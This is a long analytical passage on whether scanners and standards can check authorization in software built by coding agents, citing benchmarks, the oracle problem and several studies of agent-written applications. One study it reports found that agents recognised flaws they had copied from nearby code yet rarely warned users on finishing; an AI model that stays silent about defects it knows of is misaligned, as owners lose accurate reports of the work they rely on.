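Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested Semgrep and CodeQL on 446 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers with access to their files and command line. They first ran both tools with general rules, then added 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries written for this kind of software. Many of these additions look for a function that performs a particular operation without calling the matching guard. The table shows the percentage of vulnerabilities each setup detected.

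| Weakness | Cases | Semgrep, general rules | Semgrep, with added rules | CodeQL, general rules | CodeQL, with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 30 | 43.3 | 73.3 | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 31 | 16.1 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 80.6 |
| Incorrect authorization (CWE-863) | 77 | 23.4 | 58.4 | 9.1 | 80.5 |
| Improper authorization (CWE-285) | 18 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
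| Incomplete list of forbidden items (CWE-184) | 16 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50.0 |

The researchers read 229 of the 446 cases before writing their rules, but the rules did about as well on the other 217. On those, Semgrep rose from 21.7 to 66.8 percent and CodeQL from 13.8 to 75.1 percent.

The last column is weak evidence that CodeQL can judge authorization once it has the right rules, because the scoring was lenient. A vulnerability counted as detected if the tool gave any warning in a file that the developers later changed to fix it. By that standard, some of the 66 Semgrep warnings in the other study would have counted too, which may explain part of the gap between zero and 23.4 percent. The added rules also report only that an expected guard is missing, and don't check whether an existing guard is adequate.

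They were also noisy. When Zhang and colleagues ran the enlarged rule sets on the current version of OpenClaw, each tool gave more than 3,400 warnings. The researchers checked 25 from each tool and found only three correct, or 12 percent, even though they required only that the code match the rule's pattern. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules rather than the broad ones, which mostly use a variable's name to infer whether an attacker controls it.

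The general rules were nearly as poor at detecting path traversal as authorization flaws, so a low detection rate does not show that a weakness is design-level. Scanners miss pattern-level weaknesses whenever their lists of sources, sinks and guards do not fit the software. Someone who knows the code can often fix this by adding names to those lists. The weakness in the last row of the table resisted detection longest, because a missing list entry cannot be detected until someone specifies what the list should contain.

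Older results from outside web applications are similar. *Making Small Code LLMs More Efficient for Secure Code Review* cites a test in which six analysers for C missed between 47 and 80 percent of 192 known vulnerabilities. *CASTLE* (2025) cites Bennett, who measured detection rates of 11.2 to 26.5 percent for standard tools and 44.7 percent with improved Semgrep rules. Detection depends on the type of weakness in C and C++ too. *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) found static analysers best at detecting out-of-bounds memory access and weak on resource-management errors.

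### What a clean scan supports

A scan without warnings means that the rules that ran found nothing on the paths the tool analysed. How strong that evidence is depends on which rules ran and whether they finished. On OpenClaw's 16,433 files, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries had not finished after four hours, including those for command injection and server-side request forgery. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, CodeQL's queries found no instances of six of the twelve weakness types under study. CodeQL had no query for three of those six, so the lack of findings for those three is no evidence of whether the code contains them.

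Suppose the agent repairs (a) and (b), and the client's contract requires that a scan with a named tool and a fixed set of rules produce no warnings. This requirement is checkable because two people who run the same scan on the same code should get the same result. The marketplace would pass with ordinary rules for injection and weak hashes, but customers could still read each other's invoices and offset the price of a camera by ordering a negative quantity of lamps.

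## Why code alone cannot show that an authorization rule is right

A contract requirement for a clean scan is easy to check, but it doesn't cover who may read the invoices. The client could add a requirement that "support staff can read only the invoices they are entitled to read". A checker could then log in as a support clerk and open an invoice, but would still have to decide whether the clerk was entitled to read it.

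### What makes a requirement checkable

A checkable requirement needs stated evidence, a stated procedure, and an oracle, which is a means of deciding whether the result is right or wrong. Without an oracle, two competent checkers may examine the same evidence in the same way and still disagree.

| Requirement | Evidence | Procedure | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor's text never changes the structure of a query | The code | Trace the text to the database | The requirement itself |
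| A user gets five failed guesses at a login code | The running service | Send 50 wrong guesses and count how many it accepts | The number five |
| Support staff read only the invoices they are entitled to read | The running application | Log in as a clerk and open an invoice | None |

In the last row, the checker can complete the procedure and see the invoice open, but has nothing to compare that result with. Two checkers who had only worked for companies with strict support desks might still agree, but they would be relying on their experience rather than the requirement. A colleague from a more relaxed company could reasonably disagree.

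Testers call this the oracle problem. The term "test oracle" dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles taken from a formal specification and 245 with oracles derived from something else, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 used implicit oracles, which catch faults that are obvious in any program, such as a crash. The other 56 dealt with cases where there is no automatic oracle and a person has to judge the result.

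Barr and colleagues treat an oracle as a function D that accepts or rejects a test run *a*, meaning the inputs and the program's responses. They compare D with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which is always right.

- D is sound if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), so that every run it accepts really is acceptable.
- D is complete if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so that it accepts every acceptable run.

Suppose D rejects a run only when the server crashes or returns an error. If a clerk opens an invoice that has no ticket and the page loads normally, D accepts the run. G would reject that run at the marketplace, so D is unsound. But G would accept it at a company that lets its support desk see everything. The ground truth therefore depends on the owner as well as on the program.

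Testers have to build a separate oracle for each flaw of this kind. For the AnonVul benchmark, Yang and colleagues prepared a written specification of each vulnerability, and human reviewers compared it with the published advisory, the fix and the code. The oracle for the Graylog flaw reports a violation only if an unauthorized caller has created a working token for somebody else. The researchers also ran each oracle on the repaired version, where it had to report no violation. They could do this because the developers had already recognised and fixed each flaw, which nobody has yet done for a newly built marketplace.

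### Requirements, specifications and facts about the company

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out in the 1990s how a program relates to what its customer wants. Their paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) separates three kinds of statement, for which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* gives short definitions. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. Domain knowledge, K, describes what is true there with or without the software. A specification, S, describes what the program should do, in terms that a programmer can implement directly. The paper's best-known formula, as *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) gives it, is

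K, S ⊢ R

which means that anyone who assumes K and S can prove R. For the marketplace's support desk, the three might be:

- **R:** Support staff read an invoice only while a ticket on it is open.
- **K:** Support staff have no way to read invoices except the invoice page, each of them uses their own support account, and the ticket table is accurate.
- **S:** The invoice page sends an invoice to a support account only if the ticket table shows an open ticket on it.

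Suppose a clerk reads an invoice. K implies that the clerk used the invoice page and a support account. S then implies that the table showed an open ticket on that invoice. K also implies that the table was accurate, so the ticket really was open. R therefore follows from K and S.

If the accounts department emails the support desk a spreadsheet of all invoices every month, K is false and the proof fails. Clerks can then read invoices without a ticket even though the program meets S. A checker can compare the code with S, but to find out whether S is the right specification, it also needs R and K, which are both about the company.

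Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, describe a small computer that locks and unlocks the barrier of a turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of payments. But the customer does not require payments and entries to alternate, because a teacher might pay for a whole class and then send the children through. A programmer who had seen other turnstiles could easily have assumed that they should alternate, and inspecting the barrier would not have revealed the mistake. Jackson and Zave attribute this choice to "the customer's prerogative to determine the requirements".

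### Two clients with the same program

Suppose a second company sells office furniture. Its owner wants the three people on its support desk to be able to read every invoice so they can answer questions over the phone. The furniture company and the marketplace receive identical applications, including the two lines from defect (e) that give support staff this access.

A checker examines both applications using only the code and a general standard such as ASVS. Its verdict on this rule is V(P, T), where P is the program and T is the standard.

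1. The verdict depends only on what the checker has, which is P and T.
2. P is the same for both companies, and so is T, because it is a general standard.
3. The checker therefore gives both companies the same verdict, either pass or fail.
4. The correct verdict is fail for the marketplace and pass for the furniture company.
5. The checker is therefore wrong about one of them.

A language model used as the checker may give different verdicts on the same code, but this doesn't reduce its average number of errors. If it passes P with probability *q*, it is wrong about the marketplace with probability *q* and about the furniture company with probability 1 − *q*. These probabilities add up to 1 for any *q*, so the checker makes one error per pair of companies on average. It can avoid the error by answering "cannot tell", but then somebody else has to decide.

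Duarte and colleagues make much the same point about a page like the marketplace's invoice page (c). Identical code would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents.

The argument does not show how often a checker would be wrong in practice. That depends on how well the checker can infer the owner's answer from convention, and convention works better for (c) than for the support desk.

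Real projects may also contain a design document, a comment or a test that mentions tickets. The two projects would then no longer be identical, and a checker who reads everything might get both right. However, the checker would be using a statement of the owner's policy that somebody had put there.

The same argument applies to the agent that writes the code. The marketplace's owner asked for a support desk and did not mention tickets. If the furniture company gave its agent the same task and standard, that agent would have no reason to write different code. Whatever rule the agents chose for support staff could suit at most one of the two owners.

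### What follows for standards

The two companies suggest a broader argument about standards and design-level weaknesses. Its steps are not equally secure.

1. *Whether an application has a design-level weakness depends on its owner's intended policy.* For rules about who may do what, this is true by definition. It is less true of structural faults such as the shared database account (f), which a general rule can partly cover.
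2. *The authors of a standard write it before they know anything about the application.* This is a fact about general standards like ASVS. It does not hold for a company that writes a standard for its own product.
3. *The standard therefore does not contain the policy.* This follows wherever owners want different things. Where nearly all owners want the same thing, the standard's authors can simply include it, for instance by requiring a check on every page that shows personal records.
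4. *Meeting the standard therefore cannot establish that the authorization rules are adequate.* The two-clients argument proves this for a checker who has only the code and the standard. It does not cover a standard that requires the owner's rules in writing and tells the checker to compare the code with them, so this step needs a further argument about whether such requirements work.
5. *Only review remains.* This does not follow. The owner could state the policy before the agent starts work, perhaps in a form that a program can test.

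The last step also overstates what human reviewers can do. A reviewer who has only the code and the standard will, like any other checker, be wrong about one of the two companies. Experienced reviewers do better when they know the business or can ask someone who does. They benefit from the owner's answer, which could equally be given to the agent or to a tool.

### Hard computations and missing information

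This reason is easy to confuse with a more famous reason why programs are hard to check, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does when it runs. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Such a property is called undecidable.

The theorem covers SQL injection as well. Suppose `puzzle` is an arbitrary piece of code that has nothing to do with the database.

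```python
run(puzzle)
db.execute("SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '" + term + "'")
```

An attacker can exploit the second line only if `puzzle` eventually finishes. A tool that was always right about injection could therefore also determine whether any piece of code finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all code.

Scanners avoid this problem by checking something easier. A taint rule checks whether the visitor's text *could* reach the query, regardless of whether `puzzle` ever finishes. If `puzzle` runs forever, the warning is a false alarm, but the programmer loses nothing by fixing the line anyway. A standard can also forbid building queries from strings. That rule is stricter than necessary, but it is much easier to check and suits almost every application.

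A safe approximation is harder to find for the support desk. The strictest rule would show support staff no invoices, which would protect the marketplace's customers but leave both support desks unable to do their work. A standard could still adopt this rule as a default, because a clerk who can't open an invoice will complain, while a customer may never find out that a stranger has read theirs. The default would force each owner to decide for themselves which invoices support staff should see.

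More computing power would not help either. Suppose a machine were exempt from Rice's theorem and could list every possible request to the program with its response. The list would be the same for the marketplace and the furniture company. It would show which invoices a clerk can open, but not which ones the clerk should be able to open.

MISRA C, a set of guidelines for the C language that began in the British motor industry, distinguishes between these two difficulties. Since its 2012 edition, it has labelled each rule as decidable or undecidable. The rule against the `goto` statement is decidable, because a tool can always determine whether a program uses it. The rule against reading a variable before the program has set its value is undecidable, because the answer can depend on which path the program takes. Both are still rules, since a checker needs only the source code to apply them.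 MISRA C has a separate category, directives, for guidelines that a checker can't apply without further information, such as design documents or requirements. One directive requires all code to be traceable to documented requirements.

The same two distinctions sort the marketplace's problems:

| | The code is enough | The checker also needs the owner's policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to compute** | Does the program use `goto`? | Is the refund limit in the code the one the owner chose? |
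| **Undecidable in general** | Can a visitor's text change a query? | Can anyone obtain an invoice that the policy forbids them to read? |

Once the owner's policy is known, checking the refund limit takes a single comparison. The question about invoices is still undecidable, but a tool can approximate the answer, as it does for SQL injection.

### Guessing the policy from the code

A program's code often contains evidence of its owner's policy. If ten pages display invoices and only nine of them check for an open ticket, a checker can guess that the tenth page's missing check is a mistake without asking anybody.

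Dawson Engler and colleagues developed this idea in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), treating code as evidence of what its programmers believed. For example, a program takes a lock to keep other tasks away from shared data and releases it afterwards. If the code releases the lock in 999 of the 1,000 places where it takes one, the programmers probably believe that the two calls belong together, and the remaining place is probably an error. The team found hundreds of bugs in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems without knowing the systems' rules beforehand. When two pieces of code contradict each other, the method can show that one must be wrong, but not necessarily which one.

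Later researchers applied the same approach to authorization. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes several of their tools. AutoISES infers security rules from code and reports violations. RoleCast looks for missing checks even when their form isn't specified in advance, and MACE tests whether a program consistently enforces the conditions on its database operations. Recognising the checks in the first place is not always easy. The Android tool *ACMiner* (2019) relies on a human expert to help identify checks, because many of them test a service's own state, under various names.

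A recent example is FLINT, a tool for finding broken access control presented in *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026). In one step, FLINT lists the checks that protect each type of record and compares them across endpoints, the functions that answer outside requests. It flags an endpoint if at least two others protect the same type of record more strongly. In a plugin for Mattermost, a workplace chat application, the functions for editing and deleting a comment both checked that the comment belonged to the user, but the function for restoring a deleted comment did not. Mattermost's developers confirmed that the missing check was a vulnerability.

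However, comparison gave FLINT only one additional detection on a set of 41 known vulnerable endpoints. Most of the flaws FLINT finds do not stand out from neighbouring code in this way.

Suppose the marketplace has separate functions for support staff to view, download, print and email an invoice. The owner wants all four to require an open ticket.

| Functions that check for a ticket | What FLINT's comparison would report | What is actually wrong |
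|---|---|---|
| Four | Nothing | Nothing |
| Three | The fourth function | The fourth function |
| One | Nothing, because it needs two stronger examples | The other three |
| None | Nothing | All four |

When only one of four functions is correct, a simpler tool that followed the majority would do worse than FLINT and report the correct function as the outlier.

The application that the agent delivered belongs in the bottom row. Nobody had told the agent about the ticket rule, so it didn't apply the rule anywhere. Comparison works when a programmer knew a rule and forgot it in one place, but it can't find a rule that the programmer was never told, because the program is then consistently wrong. A single agent may also be more consistent in its misunderstandings than a team of programmers who each understood the owner slightly differently, though how often this happens would have to be measured.

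### Relying on what most applications want

A checker can also compare a program with applications in general rather than with itself. Most of FLINT's work depends on the broad assumption that whenever a request selects a stored record, the program must establish that the user may perform the requested action on that record. A language model lists where the program uses such records and which checks seem to protect them. A conventional analysis then determines whether each check does protect them.

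With this method, Yang, Kang and colleagues found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications. They confirmed each one with a working attack between two ordinary accounts. In 40 cases the program had no check, and in 41 it checked the wrong record. One business-intelligence platform checked whether a user was allowed to delete an access token, but it described the token using that user's own details instead of looking up its real owner. The check therefore always passed, and anyone who knew the identifier of a colleague's token could delete it.

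The system that Duarte and colleagues built infers what each page is supposed to guarantee, then looks for a request that would break that guarantee. It found 19 published flaws and, when run on the repaired code, correctly stopped reporting 17 of them. These results are impressive for a tool that was not given the applications' policies, and they show that many authorization flaws violate expectations that nearly all owners share.

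Tests on published flaws probably make inference look somewhat better than it is. A flaw is published only after someone has recognised it, which is easier when it violates a common expectation. Violations of a rule like the marketplace's, which only the owner and a few employees know, are less likely to be included.

The system's reports on undisclosed flaws give some idea of how often checkers agree when they have only the code. A second language model and a human security researcher independently judged a sample of reports from two versions of the system. They agreed on 85 percent of the 73 reports that both understood as claims about authorization. For the full version of the system, the model confirmed 50 percent of the reports and the researcher 42 percent. The two did not fully meet the requirement that competent checkers reach the same verdict, though some of their disagreement may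 come from misreading the code rather than from different ideas about the policy.

FLINT's false alarms are more direct evidence that the policy is missing from the code. Yang, Kang and colleagues read all 24 of the tool's highest-confidence reports on five complete applications. Eight were real or plausible vulnerabilities, seven had little impact and nine were mistaken. In five of the nine, the application allowed the access by design.

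The opposite error is also possible. FLINT accepts a check such as "the owner of the record or an administrator", because it treats an exception for privileged users as legitimate. By the same reasoning, it would presumably accept this condition on the invoice page:

```python
if invoice.buyer == user or user.role == "support":
    return invoice
```

That would be the right verdict for the furniture company and the wrong one for the marketplace.

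## Which weaknesses coding agents leave in the applications they build

The marketplace and its six defects are fictional, and a real agent might avoid some of them. Since December 2025, several teams have had coding agents build whole applications and then searched them for flaws. In small applications, the teams rarely found SQL injection like defect (a) but often found authorization and business-logic flaws like (c) and (d). However, both pattern-level and design-level flaws are still common in other tests, and the results depend heavily on the prompts, so the small-application findings alone don't show that agents now make design-level errors instead of pattern-level ones.

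### Four tests with whole applications

In December 2025, the start-up Tenzai gave five coding agents identical prompts for a shopping site, a forum and a file server (xhack-net, *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin. Tenzai's Head-to-Head Test of Five Vibe-Coders*). According to an abstract for a talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), the team looked for flaws by running three static analysers on the 15 applications and attacking them with two AI agents, one of them Tenzai's own. People verified every finding.

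In the DryRun Security test mentioned earlier, three agents added features to two applications through 30 pull requests, and DryRun's analyser scanned each pull request when it was submitted. Help Net Security reports 143 issues in total, but the final scans of the six finished versions add up to only 53. The web application's starting code already had nine issues.

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had two agents build an application for managing data-processing jobs from six consecutive prompts. Each agent built it three times in FastAPI, a Python web framework, and three times in Next.js, a JavaScript one. They tested the applications with 33 scripted attacks that had fixed pass conditions. Of these, 25 tested requirements stated in the prompts and eight tested protections that nobody had requested.

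The largest count comes from Theori, a security company that sells a scanner called Xint. Its report, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, covers 27 small applications that AI models built from scratch and one large application, Gnuboard7, an existing PHP message board that an AI had restructured to make it more secure. The report says in one place that the team proved all its findings exploitable, and in another that nobody ran them as live exploits.

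| Investigator | Agents or models | Applications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenzai | Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin | 15 small | 69 vulnerabilities (70 in the talk abstract) |
| DryRun | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | An issue in 26 of 30 pull requests |
| Ong and Vikati | Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 | 12 | Stated requirements: 92 to 96 percent passed on FastAPI, 73 to 75 on Next.js |
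| Xint | Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the small applications | 27 small, 1 large | 196 findings in the small ones, 238 in the large one |

These totals are a poor guide to which agent is safest, and the types of flaw are more informative. The five agents Tenzai tested each left between 13 and 16 vulnerabilities, and Tenzai researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin that there was no real winner (*Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*).

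### Why SQL injection was rare

None of Tenzai's 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. According to the abstract for AppSec Day Israel, the agents consistently passed values to the database separately from the command. They often failed to clean visitors' text to prevent cross-site scripting, but the frameworks they used made the text harmless when displayed.

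The other tests of small applications had similar results. The totals in Xint's chart imply only three injection flaws among the 196 findings in the small applications, though its researchers had expected many. Ong and Vikati ran Semgrep and other static tools on all 12 of their applications and got no warnings. Every session used a sound password hash, so defect (b) didn't appear either.

But other weaknesses that a general rule can describe were common. Of the 23 critical findings in Xint's small applications, 11 were exposed secrets or weak password storage. A typical case was a default signing key, which lets an attacker who knows it forge login tokens. DryRun found such keys hard-coded in the game built by each of its three agents.

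Tenzai's agents also left out controls that a general standard could easily require. xhack-net reports that none of the 15 applications had working protection against cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request. Only one application limited login attempts, and an attacker could bypass that limit by faking a header.

The weaknesses that agents avoid may be those that the framework or library already protects against. Ong and Vikati's results support this. They attribute about half of the gap between FastAPI and Next.js to six tests in which FastAPI and its usual libraries supply the protection automatically. With Next.js, the agents had to write more of the protection themselves. Claude Code's Next.js application accepted `.exe` uploads in two of three sessions, although the prompt allowed only `.csv` and `.json`.

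Injection was also more common in the large application. The chart shows 32 findings of cross-site scripting and related flaws in Gnuboard7, along with nine of command or code injection, or 17 percent of its total. But people wrote the original version, so these numbers do not show how many of the flaws the AI introduced.

### Roles, negative orders and forgotten connections

Defect (d) appeared almost exactly as described. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that four of the five agents allowed negative shop orders when Tenzai's prompts did not specify that orders had to be positive. Three also allowed products with a negative price.

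All five agents introduced server-side request forgery when Tenzai asked them for a feature that fetches a web address the user supplies. Like the weakness involving the marketplace's product photos, this one is only partly design-level.

Authorization failed in more varied ways. Codex's shop checked who owned an order only if the user had the role "shopper", so users with any other role could read everyone's orders. Claude Code made a different mistake in the function that deletes a product. 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reproduces the code, which looks roughly like this in Python:

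```python
if user:
    if user.role != "admin" and product.seller != user:
        return forbidden()
product.delete()
```

A logged-in seller can delete only their own products, but a visitor who has not logged in skips the ownership check and can delete any product.

DryRun found broken access control in both applications from all three agents, mostly sensitive operations that required no login. In the game, the server accepted scores and balances from the player's browser without checking them. The agents had written a login check for ordinary requests, but none of the finished games applied it to WebSockets, the connections that stay open during live play.

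Few owners would want any of these things, so most are failures of convention, like the marketplace's invoice page (c). A subtler flaw in Gnuboard7 let someone who managed one board edit another that they did not manage. Authorization flaws made up 28 percent of the findings in Gnuboard7, compared with 11 percent in Xint's small applications, which usually did prevent users from editing each other's posts.

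Xint concludes that detailed permissions break down as an application grows. This is plausible, since a large application has to apply the same rule in hundreds of places. But the comparison includes only one large application, which also differed from the small ones in its origin and in what the AI had to do.

### Tests in which most solutions are insecure

Other researchers have found far more insecure code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* introduces *SusVibes*, a benchmark in which agents add features to real projects at places where human developers once introduced a vulnerability. One of the best agents, SWE-Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code in 57 percent of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in only 11.8 percent.

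Newer models have not closed the gap. The security company Endor Labs ran an extended version with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. Vaughan (2026), in *The Security Decisions AI Agents Make*, gives the scores:

| Agent | Working code, percent | Working and secure, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4 | 7.8 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.0 | 8.4 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62.6 | 17.3 |

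*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, July 2026) reports another test, in which Ilya Kabanov ran four models on SusVibes and CyberSecEval, a benchmark of short snippets. Between 24 and 36 percent of the answers worked and avoided the intended flaw.

Models also fail security tests on smaller pieces of code at high rates. AppSec Santa (2026) found vulnerabilities in 26 of 89 code samples from Claude Opus 4.6, including five injection findings. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent of the security tasks.

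A difference in models cannot explain all of this, because Opus 4.6 produced five injection findings in AppSec Santa's samples, while static tools found nothing in the six applications that Ong and Vikati had it build. The amount of code in the task may matter more, because an agent that builds a whole application can choose a framework with built-in protections, while a short sample may not use a framework at all.

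The choice of tasks also affects SusVibes scores, because the benchmark includes only places where a developer has already made a security mistake, and much of an ordinary application has no such pitfall. The scores show how often agents fail at these difficult tasks. They cannot support the summary in *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), written for Endor Labs, that over 80 percent of AI-generated code contains vulnerabilities.

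SusVibes tests for one known flaw per task, so it can miss others but rarely raises a false alarm, whereas scanners look for many flaws and often report ones that aren't there. When a researcher at Invicti ran several static analysis tools on a large set of generated web applications, most of the common vulnerabilities the tools reported were not real.

Prompts probably explain less of the disagreement, because Tenzai's prompts and the basic SusVibes tasks both left out security instructions. The SusVibes scores also don't really contradict Tenzai's results on injection, because Endor Labs' version covers 77 CWE types, including both pattern-level and design-level weaknesses, and an overall score does not show how many failures belong to each.

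### Copying flaws from existing code

Agents often work on projects that already contain flaws. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether agents copy them. In their first experiment, agents wrote web back ends for 96 tasks in folders next to other, independent applications. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each neighbouring application, so they could vary its security without changing the task. A back end succeeded if it passed every functional test and resisted every prepared attack.

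Insecure neighbouring code lowered the success rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, compared with the same task in an empty project, while secure neighbouring code raised it by 4.4 points. The agents did not need this code for the task, and nobody had told them to read it.

The effect was much larger in the second experiment, in which agents filled in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project. Similar code elsewhere in the project either followed a safe pattern or contained a memory error. Across five models, the success rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect was stronger because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task.

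The researchers then asked three of the agents about the flawed code they had written. On average, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9 percent of reviews. They said in 76.5 percent of explanations that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. But they rarely warned the user when they finished. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11.8 percent of vulnerable cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

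This study covers few design-level weaknesses. The C and C++ tasks concern memory errors, which are pattern-level. Of the seven CWE types in the web tasks, only incorrect authorization depends mainly on who is allowed to do what, though the broad input validation type may include a few business rules. When the researchers made one type insecure at a time, the largest increases were in path traversal, cross-site scripting and poorly protected credentials.

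Sun and colleagues also assume that an agent can work out a secure solution from the task and the repository. This assumption excludes rules known only to the owner, such as the marketplace's requirement for an open ticket. An agent might well omit the ticket check from one invoice function and repeat the omission in the next. That consistency would make the error harder for a tool like FLINT to detect, but this experiment did not test for it.

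### What the prompts said about access

An agent can produce a flaw because nobody told it that a property was required (a *specification failure*), or because it was told and still failed to implement the property (a *capability failure*). A better standard or a written policy might prevent specification failures, but capability failures would remain even if the owner had written everything down.

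The orders with negative quantities that Tenzai reported are specification failures, because the prompts did not require positive quantities, although most shops would expect an agent to know this anyway. The authorization flaws are different because the prompts seem to have included at least some access rules as part of the required functionality. The abstract for AppSec Day Israel describes the prompts as "intentionally security neutral", but adds that agents struggled with complex authorization "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts".

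The product deletion code is the clearest capability failure. A comment in the code contains the rule that an administrator may delete any product and a seller only their own. The agent evidently had the rule when it wrote the function, but still let strangers delete any product. Codex's order page is harder to classify without the exact wording of the rule for the other roles.

Ong and Vikati's prompts, which they printed in full, include an access policy: users "should only see their own jobs", only administrators may use the administration pages, and only a job's owner may share it. On FastAPI, both agents followed these rules in every session. The only stated requirements they failed were the password hash format and the limit on search results per page.

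On Next.js, the check for administrators failed in some runs of the same prompt. This looks like a capability failure, but it could also stem from a mistake in the login system from the first prompt, which could have broken everything built on it. All six Next.js applications also failed the general functionality test. The rules were also simple, with two roles and no conditions like an open ticket or an amount above 500 euros.

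Both agents scored much lower on the eight tests for unrequested protections, with Claude Code at 41.7 percent and Codex at 39.6 percent. None of the 12 sessions produced an application that limited login attempts, and nine produced one that accepted "a" as a password. Amplifying, which published the study, calls the remaining problems "mostly prompt gaps". That description fits the failures on these eight tests better than it fits the Next.js failures.

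The other two investigations can't separate the causes. DryRun's agents worked from product specifications without security guidance, and Help Net Security does not report whether those specifications included access rules. Xint wrote a careful specification for one of its two small applications, a URL shortener, but asked only for "a simple board" for the other. Its published charts combine the findings from both, so they can't be used to compare the two.

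To tell how much of the problem comes from missing specifications, researchers would need to have agents build the same complex application once with the owner's access rules in the prompt and once without them, and test both versions against those rules.

### Has the mix of errors changed?

Showing that errors have shifted from one kind to the other requires a comparison over time, but none of the four investigators ran the same tasks with older agents. Kabanov compared generations using other researchers' 2023 CyberSecEval results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The older models solved between 44 and 61 percent of the tasks, and the new ones between 83 and 95 percent. According to Lagonsin, security did not improve as much, but this result does not separate pattern-level from design-level weaknesses.

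One type of flaw can also make up a larger percentage of the total just because agents have become better at avoiding another type. Suppose an older agent left ten injection flaws and ten authorization flaws, and a newer one leaves one injection flaw and ten authorization flaws. Authorization flaws have risen from half of the total to about 91 percent, although the newer agent is no worse at authorization.

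Commercial interests may also influence these findings. Tenzai, DryRun and Theori all sell tools that find vulnerabilities. Checkmarx, another security company, funded Kabanov's test but says it did not influence the design. DryRun has a particular reason to emphasise logic flaws, because it promotes its analyser as better at finding them than pattern-based scanners. The finding that small applications contain almost no injection flaws is more convincing, because it gives sellers of security tests little to advertise and contradicted what Xint's researchers had expected.

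The samples are small, and the agents tested are no longer current. Sun and colleagues have since tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but only on memory errors. The evidence makes it reasonable to believe that recent agents seldom leave SQL injection in small, new applications built with common frameworks, and that they often get authorization and business rules wrong. It does not show that pattern-level weaknesses have disappeared or that design-level ones have become more frequent.

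For the marketplace, this suggests that an agent would probably avoid (a) and (b), might or might not avoid (c), and would probably allow the negative number of lamps in (d) unless someone ruled it out. The published prompts contain nothing as specific as the ticket rule in (e), so these tests can't show whether an agent would follow it.

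## How standards word requirements about authorization, business logic and architecture

The ASVS requires somebody to write down who may see what and the application to enforce those rules, though it cannot contain the marketplace's ticket rule itself. The written rules give a checker something to compare the code with, which was missing at the marketplace and the furniture company. How much this helps depends on the wording of the requirements.

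Standards for secure software use roughly four kinds of wording:

- A *fixed construction* is something that the code must use or avoid.
- A *general invariant* is a property that must hold in every application, whatever its business.
- A *documented-decision pair* requires the organisation to write down a rule of its own and the application to follow it.
- A *process duty* requires developers to carry out an activity, such as assessing risks.

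ASVS 5.0.0 avoids process duties but includes many of the other kinds. Each English clause in Glama's *asvs_official.json*, a machine-readable copy of the standard, starts with "Verify that".

### Fixed constructions

Clause V1.2.4 covers defect (a), the search page that builds its SQL by joining strings. It requires parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command. It also accepts object-relational mappers (libraries that build queries from the program's objects) and any query "otherwise protected" from injection.

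A checker can usually reach a verdict by reading the code. The words "otherwise protected" leave some room for argument about whether an unusual protection works. But two competent checkers could settle that question without asking the owner, because the answer depends only on how the database treats the text.

V11.4.2 addresses defect (b) in a similar way. It requires an approved, deliberately slow function for hashing passwords. An appendix lists the approved functions, which do not include MD5.

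Some clauses require a particular mechanism but don't specify its contents. V1.3.6, on server-side request forgery, requires the application to check addresses against a list of permitted protocols, domains, paths and ports. For the marketplace's photo feature, the owner still decides what goes on that list.

### General invariants

V2.2.2 requires applications to validate input at a "trusted service layer", a part of the system that users can't tamper with, such as the marketplace's server. Suppose the agent repairs defect (d), the negative quantities, in the order form:

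```html
<input type="number" name="quantity" min="1">
```

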